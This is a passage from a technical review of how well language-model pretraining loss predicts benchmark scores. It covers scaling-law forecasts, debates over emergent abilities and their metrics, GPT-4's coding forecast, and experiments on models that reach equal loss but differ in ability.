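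Models can also have an advantage on text that resembles their training data. Gadre and colleagues fitted formulas that predict average error from loss on C4. At a loss of 2.5 nats, the formulas give an average error of 54% for models trained on C4 and 49% for models trained on RedPajama. The C4 models' low loss partly reflects familiarity with C4's style, so it overstates their general ability. Gadre and colleagues warn that using a single loss to compare models trained on different data can be misleading, and they fit a separate curve for each training dataset.

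Within one collection, the choice of validation text mattered less. Average error followed the same kind of curve when plotted against loss on C4, RedPajama or RefinedWeb, but all three contain web text. For models trained on C4, forecasts of the loss on code often failed at larger sizes and longer training. Forecasts of the loss on German web text stayed within 7.6%, even though C4's developers had filtered it for English. It is hard to tell in advance which unfamiliar validation texts will make forecasts fail.

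The reversal contradicts claim (c), that one curve holds across model families, but mostly doesn't affect claim (b), about prediction within a family. It matters most to someone who uses loss to estimate ability. A developer who trains two models with equal compute and compares their CoQA scores directly doesn't need a common validation text.

### One benchmark in two laboratories

A benchmark can also behave differently when a different laboratory runs it. Lourie and colleagues compared Gadre and colleagues' results with those of DataDecide, a 2025 project by Magnusson and colleagues that also trained language models on several collections of text. The two projects shared 10 tasks. To put both sets of results on the same axis, Lourie and colleagues measured the C4 loss of 200 DataDecide models, which covered five sizes from 20 million to 1 billion parameters, five collections and eight points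 in training.

The trend for CommonsenseQA differed the most between the two studies. Its score rose and fell as loss improved in Gadre and colleagues' results, but followed a clean scaling law in the DataDecide results. The two teams used different architectures, prompts, numbers of worked examples in the prompts, and versions of the test. One version had fewer answer choices, which raises the score a model can get by guessing.

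The format of the questions may also matter. In a multiple-choice format, the prompt lists the answers with their letters, and the model has to pick a letter. In a cloze format, the software checks which answer the model rates as the most probable continuation of the question. A small model might give the right answer the highest probability but fail to link it to its letter, so the two formats can produce different curves for the same knowledge. Lourie and colleagues list these differences without testing them separately, so we don't know which one changed the result.

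BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, showed the opposite pattern, with no apparent trend in the DataDecide results but a trend in those of Gadre and colleagues. Lourie and colleagues explain that the DataDecide models covered too narrow a range of losses. If accuracy rises by 10 points for each nat that loss falls, models that span 0.2 nats should differ by only 2 points, which noise can hide. Models that span a whole nat would differ by 10 points, enough to make the trend plain.

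On MMLU, scores rose in both projects, but the shape of the trend and the amount of noise differed greatly.

These examples show that a benchmark's predictability depends partly on its prompts, its scoring and the models tested. The 39% is therefore weaker evidence about text in general, since CommonsenseQA would count as irregular in one laboratory and regular in the other. Forecasters also can't assume that a curve from someone else's experiment will hold in their own. Lourie and colleagues limit their conclusion to "current practice" and suggest that better measurement methods may make downstream scaling more reliable, much as training neural networks became routine once researchers understood it better.

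### One curve for each task

Some later results are much tidier. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, the training runs fell on one curve for average performance and on one curve for each separate task. The models had 14 million to 600 million parameters. Some trained on each text once, some trained on it up to 64 times, and others also trained on paraphrases written by another language model.

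Five easier tests, including HellaSwag, LAMBADA and OpenBookQA, used ordinary accuracy, so the result doesn't depend entirely on replacing accuracy with a smoother measure. HellaSwag also follows loss closely here, which supports the suspicion that Gadre and colleagues' poor HellaSwag forecasts came from the fit.

For harder tests, the researchers used the bits per byte of the correct answer, which can improve while accuracy stays the same. Suppose the probability of the right answer rises from 0.10 to 0.20, and that of a wrong answer rises from 0.15 to 0.30. The right answer now takes one bit less to encode, but the wrong answer is still more probable. Some tasks that Lourie and colleagues would call trendless or breakthrough may therefore look regular in this study only because it uses a different metric.

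All the original text came from one collection, Dolma-3, and the paraphrases were made from it. The researchers conclude that validation loss predicts ability regardless of training settings, but they didn't vary the source of the data, and the CoQA comparison failed when the source differed. They tested their loss formula on larger models than those used to fit it, but they report no such test for the benchmark curves, which they fitted to results they already had.

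### Hundreds of settings for each small model

Another reply comes from Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Small-Scale Experiments* that many scaling laws look unreliable because researchers haven't sufficiently tuned the small models they use to make forecasts. Tuning means trying different values for settings such as the learning rate and keeping the best result.

They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested the forecasts on models with up to 268 million. With 4 combinations of settings per scale, no scaling law was visible. With 16, the data were too noisy to estimate one reliably. With 64, a law appeared but its forecasts were imprecise, and with 256 they were accurate. Other choices, such as whether to count the parameters that convert tokens into the network's internal numbers, mattered less.

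Small models need more tuning because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations of settings gave a loss within 0.1 bits per character of the best possible value. At 134 million parameters, 28.1% did. If the tries are independent, four tries have a 28% chance of finding such a combination for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger one. With 64 tries, the chance for the smaller model is over 99%. With too few tries, small models look worse than they should by varying amounts, which distorts the curve through them.

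This law predicts pretraining loss, so the finding supports claim (a) and bears only indirectly on benchmarks. The law can improve the first step of a two-step forecast, from compute to loss. It might have helped Gadre and colleagues, who tuned their models at 20 tokens per parameter and reused the settings elsewhere. Their models with only 5 tokens per parameter deviated from the trend, and they suspected poor tuning.

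Better tuning is less likely to make the plots of benchmark scores against loss more regular. If a badly tuned model has a higher loss and correspondingly weaker abilities, its point still falls on the same curve. The tuning study assumes that models trained on the same data with the same loss have similar abilities, whatever their settings. If that is true, poor tuning can't explain why 28 of the 46 tasks were irregular.

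Lourie and colleagues checked the assumption with two versions of the transformer that differ in where they place normalization layers, which keep internal values in a stable range. On several easy benchmarks, both versions followed the same trend between loss and accuracy. The researchers chose tasks on which small models already show some ability, so this check doesn't cover harder and more irregular tasks.

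The study distinguishes between improving a model and predicting what it will be able to do. If the data stay fixed and equal loss means equal ability, a design that reaches each loss with less compute is better, even if nobody can say which abilities will appear at that loss. A forecaster does need to know which abilities will appear. The study warns against extending a curve too far even when predicting only loss, because fits to separate samples of 128 runs agreed near the data but gave very different estimates of the irreducible loss.

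### Validation text made from benchmark topics

Better validation text might make loss less misleading. In *SuperValid*, Sun, Tian and colleagues (2026) built validation texts to match particular abilities. They grouped 16 benchmarks into six domains: knowledge, basic mathematics, intermediate mathematics, code generation, code completion and reasoning.

For each domain, the researchers used a language model to list the concepts and kinds of reasoning that the benchmark questions required. They then searched a large collection of web text for related passages and used a second language model to remove the irrelevant ones. Finally, they used a language model to rewrite the remaining material as new explanations, questions and solutions. This produced 86,102 texts on the same subjects as the benchmarks, in different formats.

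The team measured the loss $L$ of published models on these texts and fitted an S-shaped curve for each domain:

$$f(L) = c + \frac{1-c}{1+e^{\,\alpha(L-\beta)}}$$

Here $c$ is the score from guessing, $\beta$ is the loss at the middle of the climb, and $\alpha$ sets how steep the climb is. The models came from several developers and included Qwen3, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, so this tests claim (c), which often fails for ordinary validation loss. The average squared error was 0.00151 on a scale from 0 to 1, or a typical error of about 4 percentage points.

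In a separate experiment, Sun and colleagues trained three models with different architectures and data mixtures. The new loss tracked the models' benchmark scores well, while ordinary validation loss did not. When they changed the training data partway through a run, the relationship between ordinary loss and ability jumped, but the relationship between the new loss and ability stayed continuous.

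This is the most direct answer to the CoQA problem, but it has weaknesses. The validation texts come from the benchmark questions, so a close match between loss and score is partly built in. The match is also little evidence about abilities that have no benchmark yet. A developer who trained on material resembling the benchmarks could lower the loss and raise the scores without a comparable gain in wider ability. The paper also defines its loss per token, and the published models use different tokenizers, so comparisons between the models are harder to interpret.

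Sun and colleagues also predict the average score in each domain, rather than scores on single benchmarks, to reduce the influence of any one test's format. Each average covers only two or three benchmarks, so it smooths out much less than an average of 17 or 46. But the reported error appears to describe how well each curve fits the models used to draw it. A harder test would fit the curves first, then use them to predict the scores of stronger models released later.

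## GPT-4's predicted coding score and abilities that appear suddenly

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported that it had forecast part of the model's coding score before training ended. The forecast was correct, but most of the text benchmarks that Lourie and colleagues sorted were irregular. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) also describes a task on which the trend among smaller models would have given the wrong prediction for GPT-4.

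OpenAI's developers first forecast GPT-4's final loss. They trained small models with the same method, each using at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute, and fitted a power law with an irreducible loss term to the results. The forecast was accurate. They measured the loss on OpenAI's own code, which was not in the training data.

They then forecast results on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems with automatic tests, from models with no more than 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute. For each problem they estimated a pass rate, the share of a model's attempts that pass the tests. Over a set $P$ of problems, the average negative logarithm of the pass rate roughly followed a power law in compute $C$:

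$$-\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i\in P}\ln\left(\text{pass rate}_i\right) = \alpha\, C^{-k}$$

This kind of law can predict a large rise from a low score. Suppose a small model passes each problem 20% of the time, so the left side is 1.61. If 1,000 times more compute divides this number by four, the result is 0.40, which corresponds to a pass rate of 67%.

The developers left the 15 hardest problems out of the forecast because a pass rate of zero has no logarithm and very low rates take too many attempts to estimate. They divided the other 149 into six groups by difficulty and published the plot for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. They say the predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 scored below the prediction for the easiest group.

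The exclusion matters because problems that small models never solve are the ones on which an ability could appear suddenly. The coding forecast also predicted pass rate directly from compute, so it doesn't test the link between loss and pass rate.

### A task that got worse and then better

The task with the misleading trend was Hindsight Neglect, which asks whether someone was right to take a bet. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the correct answer depends on the bet's expected value, not its outcome. Suppose a bet has a 90% chance of losing 50 dollars and a 10% chance of winning 20, and the bettor wins. Taking the bet was still a mistake, because it loses 43 dollars on average.

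The prompt first shows some solved examples, and in all of them the good bets won and the bad bets lost. The examples therefore fit two rules, judging a bet by its expected value or by its outcome, but the rules give different answers to the test question. A model that can follow neither rule guesses and gets about half the questions right. A model that learns to judge by outcome but can't work out expected values gets most of them wrong. A better model may work out the expected values and answer more of them correctly.

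Accuracy on Hindsight Neglect fell as OpenAI's models grew, a case of inverse scaling, until GPT-4 reversed the decline. Extrapolating from the smaller models' results would have predicted lower accuracy for GPT-4. The two-rule account fits the reversal, but OpenAI did not test it. GPT-4 also differed from the earlier models in its data and training, so size may not be the only cause.

### Twenty tokens that must all be right

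A score can climb unevenly even when loss falls evenly and nothing odd happens inside the model. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, demonstrate this with a short calculation. If the loss per answer token is $L$, the model gives each right token a probability of about $e^{-L}$. If an answer counts only when all $n$ tokens are right, then

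$$\text{accuracy} \approx \left(e^{-L}\right)^n = e^{-nL}$$

The table applies this to a 20-token answer, assuming that every token is equally hard and that each one is sampled from the model's probabilities.

| Probability of each right token | Loss per answer token (nats) | Average number of wrong tokens | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.357 | 6 | 0.08% |
| 0.80 | 0.223 | 4 | 1.2% |
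| 0.90 | 0.105 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.2 | 82% |

Between the first two rows, the loss falls by 0.13 nats and the score rises by about 1 point. Between 0.90 and 0.99, the loss falls by less than 0.10 nats and the score rises by 70 points. The number of wrong tokens falls steadily. On a 100-question test, the model in the first row would probably score zero, and someone looking only at accuracy would conclude that it had no ability.

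A forecaster who knows the loss on the answers can predict all of this, since the last column follows from the second. But pretraining loss is an average over all kinds of text, so it doesn't give the loss on the answers.

Even the average loss on the answers may not be enough to predict how many the model gets right, because questions differ in difficulty. Suppose the average is 0.105 nats, as in the third row. If all the questions are equally hard, the model gets 12% right. If it gives each token a probability of 1 in half the answers and 0.81 in the other half, the average loss is the same, but it gets 51% right.

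Tokens within an answer also differ in how hard they are to predict. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that errors cluster in a few key tokens, while grammar and context almost fully determine the rest. If only 5 of the 20 tokens were uncertain, each with a 0.90 probability of being correct, the answer would be right 59% of the time instead of 12%. The paper also argues that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the length of the text, so accuracy should fall more slowly as answers get longer than the simple formula predicts.

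### Probability on the wrong options

Answer length can't explain sudden changes on multiple-choice tests, where the answer may be a single letter. There the difficulty comes from the wrong options, as Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) showed in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*

In their example, a model assigns a probability of 0.4 to the right answer on a four-option question. The model chooses correctly if each wrong option has a probability of 0.2, but incorrectly if one wrong option has the remaining 0.6. The loss on the right answer is 0.92 nats in both cases, so this loss alone doesn't determine whether the model chooses correctly.

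The team measured the effect on five families of language models and 12 benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how strongly the models' results correlated with their training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of hard science questions, the log probability of the right answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. When they rescaled the probabilities to count only the listed options, the share fell to about 40%. It fell further when they recorded only whether the model chose correctly. Other benchmarks showed the same pattern.

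Averaging over many questions doesn't fully remove the problem. When probability moves from one wrong option to another, accuracy changes only if one of them was competing with the right answer, so these shifts don't cancel out the way random errors would. The probabilities of right and wrong options tended to rise together, but for a given probability of the right answer, the probabilities of the wrong options varied by several orders of magnitude.

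These correlations are for single questions, and a benchmark's overall score is steadier than the scores on its individual questions. They reveal a source of irregularity but don't measure how much of it remains in the overall score. They also relate scores to compute rather than to pretraining loss, though the two move closely together within a model family.

### Jumps from the model or from the metric

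In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They collected dozens of examples in which accuracy stayed near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then climbed well above it. GPT-3 models began to add three-digit numbers at 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models did so at 68 billion.

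One example is Word in Context, a test of word meaning, on which GPT-3 and Chinchilla scored no better than chance at any size. GPT-3's developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later scored above chance without the changes they proposed, using 540 billion parameters and about five times the compute of the largest earlier models.

Wei and colleagues plotted most scores against compute. Within a model family, loss falls smoothly as compute increases, so a score that jumps when plotted against compute should also jump when plotted against loss. They had already considered whether the scoring method caused the jumps. On six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, loss on the correct answers improved as small models grew, even while their scores stayed flat. They thought the metric could explain the jumps only in part,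 because many occurred on classification tasks, which don't require a long exact answer.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo went further with the metric explanation, arguing that sudden jumps come mainly from metrics that turn gradual progress into a pass or a fail. They tested this on GPT-3-type models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. On multiplication and addition problems with four- or five-digit answers, accuracy jumped as the models got larger. When they scored the same outputs by the number of wrong tokens, the improvement was smooth. Using larger test sets, they also found that even the smallest models did slightly better than chance, which the original tests had too few questions to detect.

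They then examined the jumps that others had reported on BIG-Bench and found that over 92% occurred under two metrics, exact match and one that marks multiple-choice answers as right or wrong. This count would be stronger evidence if it were compared with how often BIG-Bench uses each metric, since a metric that is used more often will produce more jumps. But changing the metric also removed the jumps in LaMDA's results on the tasks they checked.

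Their last experiment used vision models. They wrote that they knew of no abrupt transitions in these models' abilities, and they tried to create one. They trained networks of increasing size to reconstruct small pictures and counted a reconstruction as successful only if its error was below a fixed limit. Success appeared suddenly as the networks grew.

Image models may seem to improve more smoothly than text models partly because researchers score them differently, using metrics such as FID that have no pass mark. GenEval, however, marks each picture as a pass or a fail, and scores on some of the skills it tests were uneven in the Stable Diffusion 3 study.

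The metric explanation has a practical limit because many users need the whole answer to be correct. A phone number with one wrong digit is useless, and a program that almost passes its tests may be too. A jump in exact accuracy can therefore be a real jump in usefulness, even if the model improved gradually. A smoother metric helps a forecaster only if it also predicts when the useful score will rise. Brier score curves can be smooth but still hard to extrapolate. This continuous metric had removed jumps in the earlier study, but Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that it didn't restore the lost correlation with compute.

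### A threshold at 2.2 nats

The main reply to the metric explanation came from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on a mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested copies saved during training on 12 tasks. They plotted the results against training loss, so the experiment directly addresses how loss relates to quality.

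On eight tasks, scores rose from the start as loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats, and then climbed. Those four were MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and school mathematics problems from GSM8K in English and Chinese. Models of all three sizes began to improve at about the same loss.

For MMLU and C-Eval, Du and colleagues replaced accuracy with two continuous measures, the probability of the right option and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options. Both measures still showed a threshold. The Brier score had improved somewhat before the threshold, but the model may not have been learning answers, because spreading probability more evenly across the options can also improve the score. On four-option questions, a model that puts all its probability on a random option has an average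 Brier score of 1.5, while one that gives each option a quarter scores 0.75, and lower is better.

Learning to handle the multiple-choice format can't fully explain the threshold, because RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the start. Du and colleagues suspect that the threshold exists because the four tasks are harder. For GSM8K, they checked only whether the final answer was right, so the all-or-nothing effect could explain that threshold.

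The 2.2-nat figure is specific to their text mixture and tokenizer, so another developer couldn't adopt it. Within this family, though, models with equal loss still had equal scores. The four tasks therefore resemble Lourie and colleagues' breakthrough tasks, where scores are closely tied to loss but hard to extrapolate.

Some later work also finds jumps that remain when the metric changes. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, disputes the metric explanation and discusses jumps where results form two clusters across random seeds, which set the random choices in training. Suppose 10% of runs learn a task at one model size, 50% at the next and 90% at the largest. The average score rises steadily, but each run either learns the task or fails. A developer who can afford only one large run can't rely on the average, and a continuous score wouldn't remove the gap between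 the clusters.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts much of the criticism of pass-or-fail metrics, yet reports discontinuous behaviour in small models under continuous measures. In their 2026 study of small-scale experiments, Lourie, Cho and colleagues review earlier work and conclude that a careful choice of metric reduces the irregularity but doesn't eliminate it. That seems the best reading of the evidence. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo showed that many reported jumps depend on how answers are scored, but their arithmetic results don't rule out real thresholds on other tasks.

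### Below chance while the loss improves

Performance can also get worse during a single training run while the loss keeps improving. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) studied this in Pythia, a family of open language models with copies saved throughout training. The model has to continue a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went to the park, and Tom threw the ball to", where the right continuation is "Anna". They recorded how often the model rated the right name as more likely than the repeated one, so random guessing would score 50%.

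The accuracy of the Pythia model with 160 million parameters fell to 31.7% after 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, then recovered and ended close to 100%. Its loss on a fixed sample of text kept falling, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000. Accuracy also dipped in the Pythia models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. In nine more runs of the small model with different random choices, accuracy fell below chance every time, with an average low of 27.7%. When the test used new names and sentences, the low was 34.2%.

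A pass-or-fail metric can't explain this dip, because a continuous measure reversed as well. At the low point, the wrong name was on average about twice as probable as the right one. By the end of training, the right name was much more probable.

Dahiya and Blondin traced the dip to two processes that develop at different times. Some attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in a text, learn early to copy the repeated name into the output. Another head, which lowers the probability of the repeated name, develops later. When the researchers put the later head's final parameters into the early models, they recovered 35% to 68% of the improvement that training eventually brought.

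The example also shows how the loss on the right answer can mislead. At the low point, the right name had an average probability of 0.012. An untrained model, which spreads its probability over about 50,000 tokens, would give it roughly 0.00002. The model had learned a lot about which words could come next, but the probability of the wrong name had risen even more.

The dip occurs in small models, on one narrow task, and early enough in training that a forecaster who looked only at finished models would miss it. It is still strong evidence that a particular ability can decline while average loss improves, because the data, architecture and tokenizer stayed the same throughout each run.

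### Forecasting accuracy in two steps

Meta's developers tried to avoid the weaknesses of average loss when they forecast benchmark results for Llama 3, their 2024 family of language models. They first used training compute to predict the loss on a benchmark's correct answers, then converted that loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve similar to the one Sun and colleagues fitted to their benchmark-based texts. The loss on correct answers usually changes smoothly, and the curve allows for accuracy that stays flat and then rises.

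A small error in the loss forecast can cause a large error in the accuracy forecast. If accuracy near the middle of the climb rises by 1.5 points for each 0.01 nats that the loss falls, a loss forecast that is 0.05 nats too high makes the accuracy forecast 7.5 points too low. On the flat parts of the curve, the same error hardly changes the accuracy forecast. The developer also needs models on both sides of the bend to fit the curve. Meta was able to include older Llama 2 models, which had used more compute than the small models trained for the forecast.

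*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) tested this approach by fitting separate loss laws and S-curves for 17 tasks, then combining the results to predict CORE, an average over 22 tasks on which guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 1. For a larger model left out of all the fits, the forecast was 0.3837, close to the measured score of 0.3865. Averaging across tasks helps accuracy here, and the researchers had selected the 17 tasks beforehand. They didn't use ordinary validation loss, so the result doesn't show that that loss would have worked equally well.

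*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) compares validation loss with a more task-specific measure. The researchers used the first 80,000 training steps of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, to predict its accuracy after 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as many. They made separate forecasts from loss on web text, from compute, and from measures of how the model handled expert solutions to the target task. The table gives the typical error of each forecast in percentage points.

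| Basis of the forecast | HellaSwag | Average over tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on web text | 9.4 | 5.9 |
| Compute | 10.5 | 5.5 |
| Measures from expert solutions | 0.3 | 2.4 |

Loss on web text predicted no better than compute on average, even though it was measured on the model itself. The measures from expert solutions more than halved the error. The researchers think this is because these measures concern the task itself, whereas loss and compute are the same for every task. The comparison follows one model through training, so it doesn't show how well each method predicts across model sizes.

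*Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (2025) reports a similar pattern in forecasts for a 70-billion-parameter model. The method that predicted scores from general training or validation loss underestimated the model's results on MATH and MMLU-Pro, two hard tests. The paper's own method groups questions by difficulty, much as OpenAI did with HumanEval, and its forecasts were off by 1.55 points on average and 2.68 at worst. Those figures come from the team that designed the method, so an independent test would be more convincing.

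Predicting the loss on the answers first, and then accuracy from that loss, doesn't always improve a forecast. Krajewski and colleagues fitted several methods to models trained with up to $6\times10^{21}$ operations, then predicted the accuracy of larger ones. Forecasts made directly from compute consistently beat the two-step forecasts. In one case the two-step curve fitted the smaller models better than a direct curve did, but failed on the larger ones. This disagrees with the good CORE forecast, but the two studies used different tasks, and CORE is an average.

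Some forecasters use a general capability score instead of loss. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) first predicts such a score and then uses it to predict how well AI agents will perform, assuming that one underlying ability drives many results. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single number, has risen fairly steadily over time. That trend is little evidence about pretraining loss, because it plots scores against dates, for models from many developers with different data and later training. The index could rise steadily because loss predicts quality well, or because it averages many benchmarks that each follow loss poorly.

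## Language models with equal loss and unequal ability

Du and colleagues' three models scored alike whenever their training losses matched, but all three were trained on the same text by the same method. To find out what else affects ability, researchers need to hold the loss fixed and change other factors. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* does this with artificial text, for which the lowest possible loss can be calculated.

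### Three ways to match the loss and change the ability

The model learned to predict one hidden token in each sentence from the tokens on both sides. One set of sentences came from a random grammar, another from a hidden Markov model (a process that moves between unseen states and produces a token from each), and the most realistic set from OPT, an existing language model. The team knew how each set was generated, so they could calculate the true probability of every hidden token and therefore the irreducible loss. It was 3.196 nats for the grammar, 3.758 for the hidden Markov model and 1.865 for OPT.

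The researchers trained networks until the loss was close to this floor. To see what a network had learned, they trained it further on a new task or trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on its internal values. For the grammar, the new tasks were to identify hidden grammatical categories at different places in the sentence.

Researchers found three ways to produce language models with nearly the same loss but different abilities, including longer training and larger networks. Continuing to train after the loss had stopped falling raised accuracy by 1.6% on a grammar task and 4.0% on a hidden Markov task. Using a larger network raised probe accuracy by 6.9% on the grammar task, 4.5% on the hidden Markov task and 2.0% on the OPT text.

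For the last method, the team added a training objective designed to worsen performance on later tasks without changing the pretraining loss. They also tested a hypothetical model, a lookup table whose internal values are the true probabilities. The results table shows probe accuracy on two grammar tasks. Both trained networks have 235 million parameters.

| Model | Pretraining loss (nats) | Task A | Task B |
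|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Sabotaged training | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The two trained networks have slightly different losses. The ordinary one is 0.008 nats above the floor and the sabotaged one is 0.010 above it, so the sabotaged network's reducible loss is 25% higher. But reducible loss can't explain the results, because the lookup table has none and scores worst on both tasks.

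The pretraining loss depends only on the probabilities that a model outputs. Two networks can output the same probabilities but compute them differently, and the results of a probe or further training depend on how they compute them. The lookup table outputs the correct probabilities but doesn't represent the grammar in a form that a simple classifier can read.

If two models output exactly the same probabilities, they also give the same answers to the same prompts. The experiment therefore shows that loss doesn't determine how well a model adapts, but it doesn't show that loss fails to determine what the model can already do. Real language models also have losses well above the lowest achievable loss, where two models with the same average loss can produce different outputs.

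### Flat and sharp minima

The researchers link adaptability to *flatness*, which describes how little the loss rises when the parameters change slightly. If a network sits at a minimum $\theta^*$ and its parameters shift by a small amount $\delta$, then

$$L(\theta^*+\delta) \approx L(\theta^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta$$

The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. If the weights shift randomly with variance $s^2$ in every direction, the loss rises on average by $\tfrac{1}{2}s^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(H)$, so a smaller trace means a flatter minimum.

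On a third grammar task, the ordinary network had a trace of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7%, while the sabotaged one had a trace of 19.3 and an accuracy of 50.2%. Among networks of different sizes with almost equal loss, the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 as probe accuracy rose from 40.4% to 50.5%.

Ordinary training may favour flat minima because text is unpredictable. Even a perfect model has some loss on every batch of examples, so each update still pushes its parameters around. At a minimum of the loss, these random pushes are strongest in the directions where the loss curves most. The researchers proved that, for a simple optimizer with a very small learning rate, the pushes gradually move the network along the set of equally good solutions towards a lower trace. A larger network can reproduce the function of any smaller one, so its flattest solution should be at least as flat.

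A language made only of brackets illustrates why flatness could help. Every sentence in it has as many left brackets as right ones, so a network can predict a hidden bracket by counting the two kinds. It can also do so by combining many random features that happen to give the right answer. Both solutions reach the lowest possible loss, but the counting solution also works on unbalanced sentences, and the researchers proved that the flattest solution does too.

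The proof covers a one-layer network on a toy language. In the larger experiments, flatness and accuracy rise together, which doesn't show that one causes the other. The researchers say that reaching the lowest possible loss on real text takes too much compute for now, so these experiments can't show how large the effect is in practice.

### Training text and the loss-to-loss curve

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, studied the same question with real text and models well above their floor. They plotted each model's loss on general text against its loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions, and found that the points usually followed a power law with two floors:

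$$L_{\text{test}} \approx K\,(L_{\text{val}} - E_{\text{val}})^{\kappa} + E_{\text{test}}$$

$L_{\text{val}}$ is the loss on general text, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the loss on the answers. Each $E$ is the lowest loss that a model trained on a given collection could reach on that text, and $K$ and $\kappa$ are fitted constants.

The team trained Llama models, which are transformers, and Mamba models, which process text by updating a running state instead of using attention. With published models from other developers, they used over 6,000 checkpoints. These are copies of models saved during training, so there were far fewer independent training runs. The team measured loss on samples from five text collections and on nine benchmarks, including HellaSwag and MMLU. Then they changed one factor at a time and checked whether the new models fell on the old curve.

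| Factor | Versions compared | Shift in the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | FineWeb-Edu, C4, versions of The Pile | Substantial |
| Tokenizer | Vocabularies of about 50,000 and 128,000 tokens | Minor, with loss in bits per byte |
| Architecture | Llama, GPT, Mamba | Very slight |
| Model size | 59 to 420 million parameters in their own models | Negligible |
| Context length | 1,024 to 3,076 tokens | Negligible |
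| Optimizer settings | Optimizer, learning rate, schedule, weight decay | Negligible |

Even removing duplicates from The Pile, a mixed collection of text, moved the curve slightly. Gadre and colleagues' fits suggest that a larger change in training text can produce a 5-point gap in accuracy, as between models trained on C4 and on RedPajama with the same loss on C4.

The tokenizer's effect is not fully settled. Some published models deviated from the team's curves, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues suspect that these models' shared input and output parameters are the reason. Their conclusion names the tokenizer as a dominant factor alongside the data, which contradicts the minor effect in their experiments.

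Within a single training collection, these results strongly support claim (b), that quality is predictable from loss, and extend it to different architectures. They also show that claim (c) fails for text because the curve shifts when the data change. But a predictable loss on the answers doesn't guarantee correct answers. One Mamba model's loss on the ARC Challenge answers followed the law closely, yet the model never beat chance.

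Mayilvahanan and colleagues modelled their study on research into image classifiers, whose accuracy on one set of pictures strongly predicts their accuracy on another, largely regardless of the model. For networks that match pictures with captions, earlier researchers found that few changes mattered besides more diverse training data. This work is a reason to doubt that only text models depend so heavily on their data, though it didn't cover models that generate images.

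The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested what models already output, while *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* tested how well models adapt. The networks in the second study were also close to the minimum loss, where losses differ too little to predict much.

### Very deep networks

One apparent exception involves models that had not been fine-tuned. In *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, Chen and Wei (2026) trained two conventional networks with 3 billion parameters each on the same 250 billion tokens. The wide network had 128 layers and the deep one had 512, counting the attention and feed-forward parts of each block as separate layers. The wide network reached a clearly lower training loss, but the two had almost the same average score on 14 benchmarks, 52.2 for the wide network and 52.3 for the deep one.

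The wide network scored higher on eight benchmarks and the deep one on six. On GSM8K, the deep network scored 38.1 and the wide one 35.3, but the test has 1,319 problems, so the difference is only about one and a half standard errors. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* cites an earlier study in which a narrow, deep transformer also did better than a wide, shallow one with the same loss.

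The learning rate complicates the comparison, because Chen and Wei trained the deep network at twice the rate of the wide one. When they trained it at the wide network's rate, it averaged only 49.4. The learning rate therefore changed the score far more than the difference between the two networks did.

Chen and Wei report a similar mismatch for KEEL, their new design for very deep networks. At a low learning rate, a conventional network had slightly lower training loss than KEEL but averaged 49.5 on the benchmarks, while KEEL averaged 50.5.

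The result counts against the strict rule that loss alone determines ability for a given training text, because the wide network's lower loss did not lead to higher scores. It is weak evidence against the rule as a rough guide, because the average scores differ by 1 point or less and the team reports a single score for each setting. These networks are also many times deeper than the ones Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained, so the curve may shift with architecture only in extreme designs.

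Small errors in predicting benchmark scores matter more to developers than to long-range forecasters. An error of one point is minor across a hundredfold increase in compute, but it can reverse the ranking of two settings that give nearly the same loss.

### Weight decay and fine-tuning

Before releasing a pretrained model, developers usually *fine-tune* it, which means training it for a shorter time on selected examples, such as instructions with good responses. Fine-tuning changes the network's parameters, so differences between models that don't show up in the pretraining loss can start to matter.

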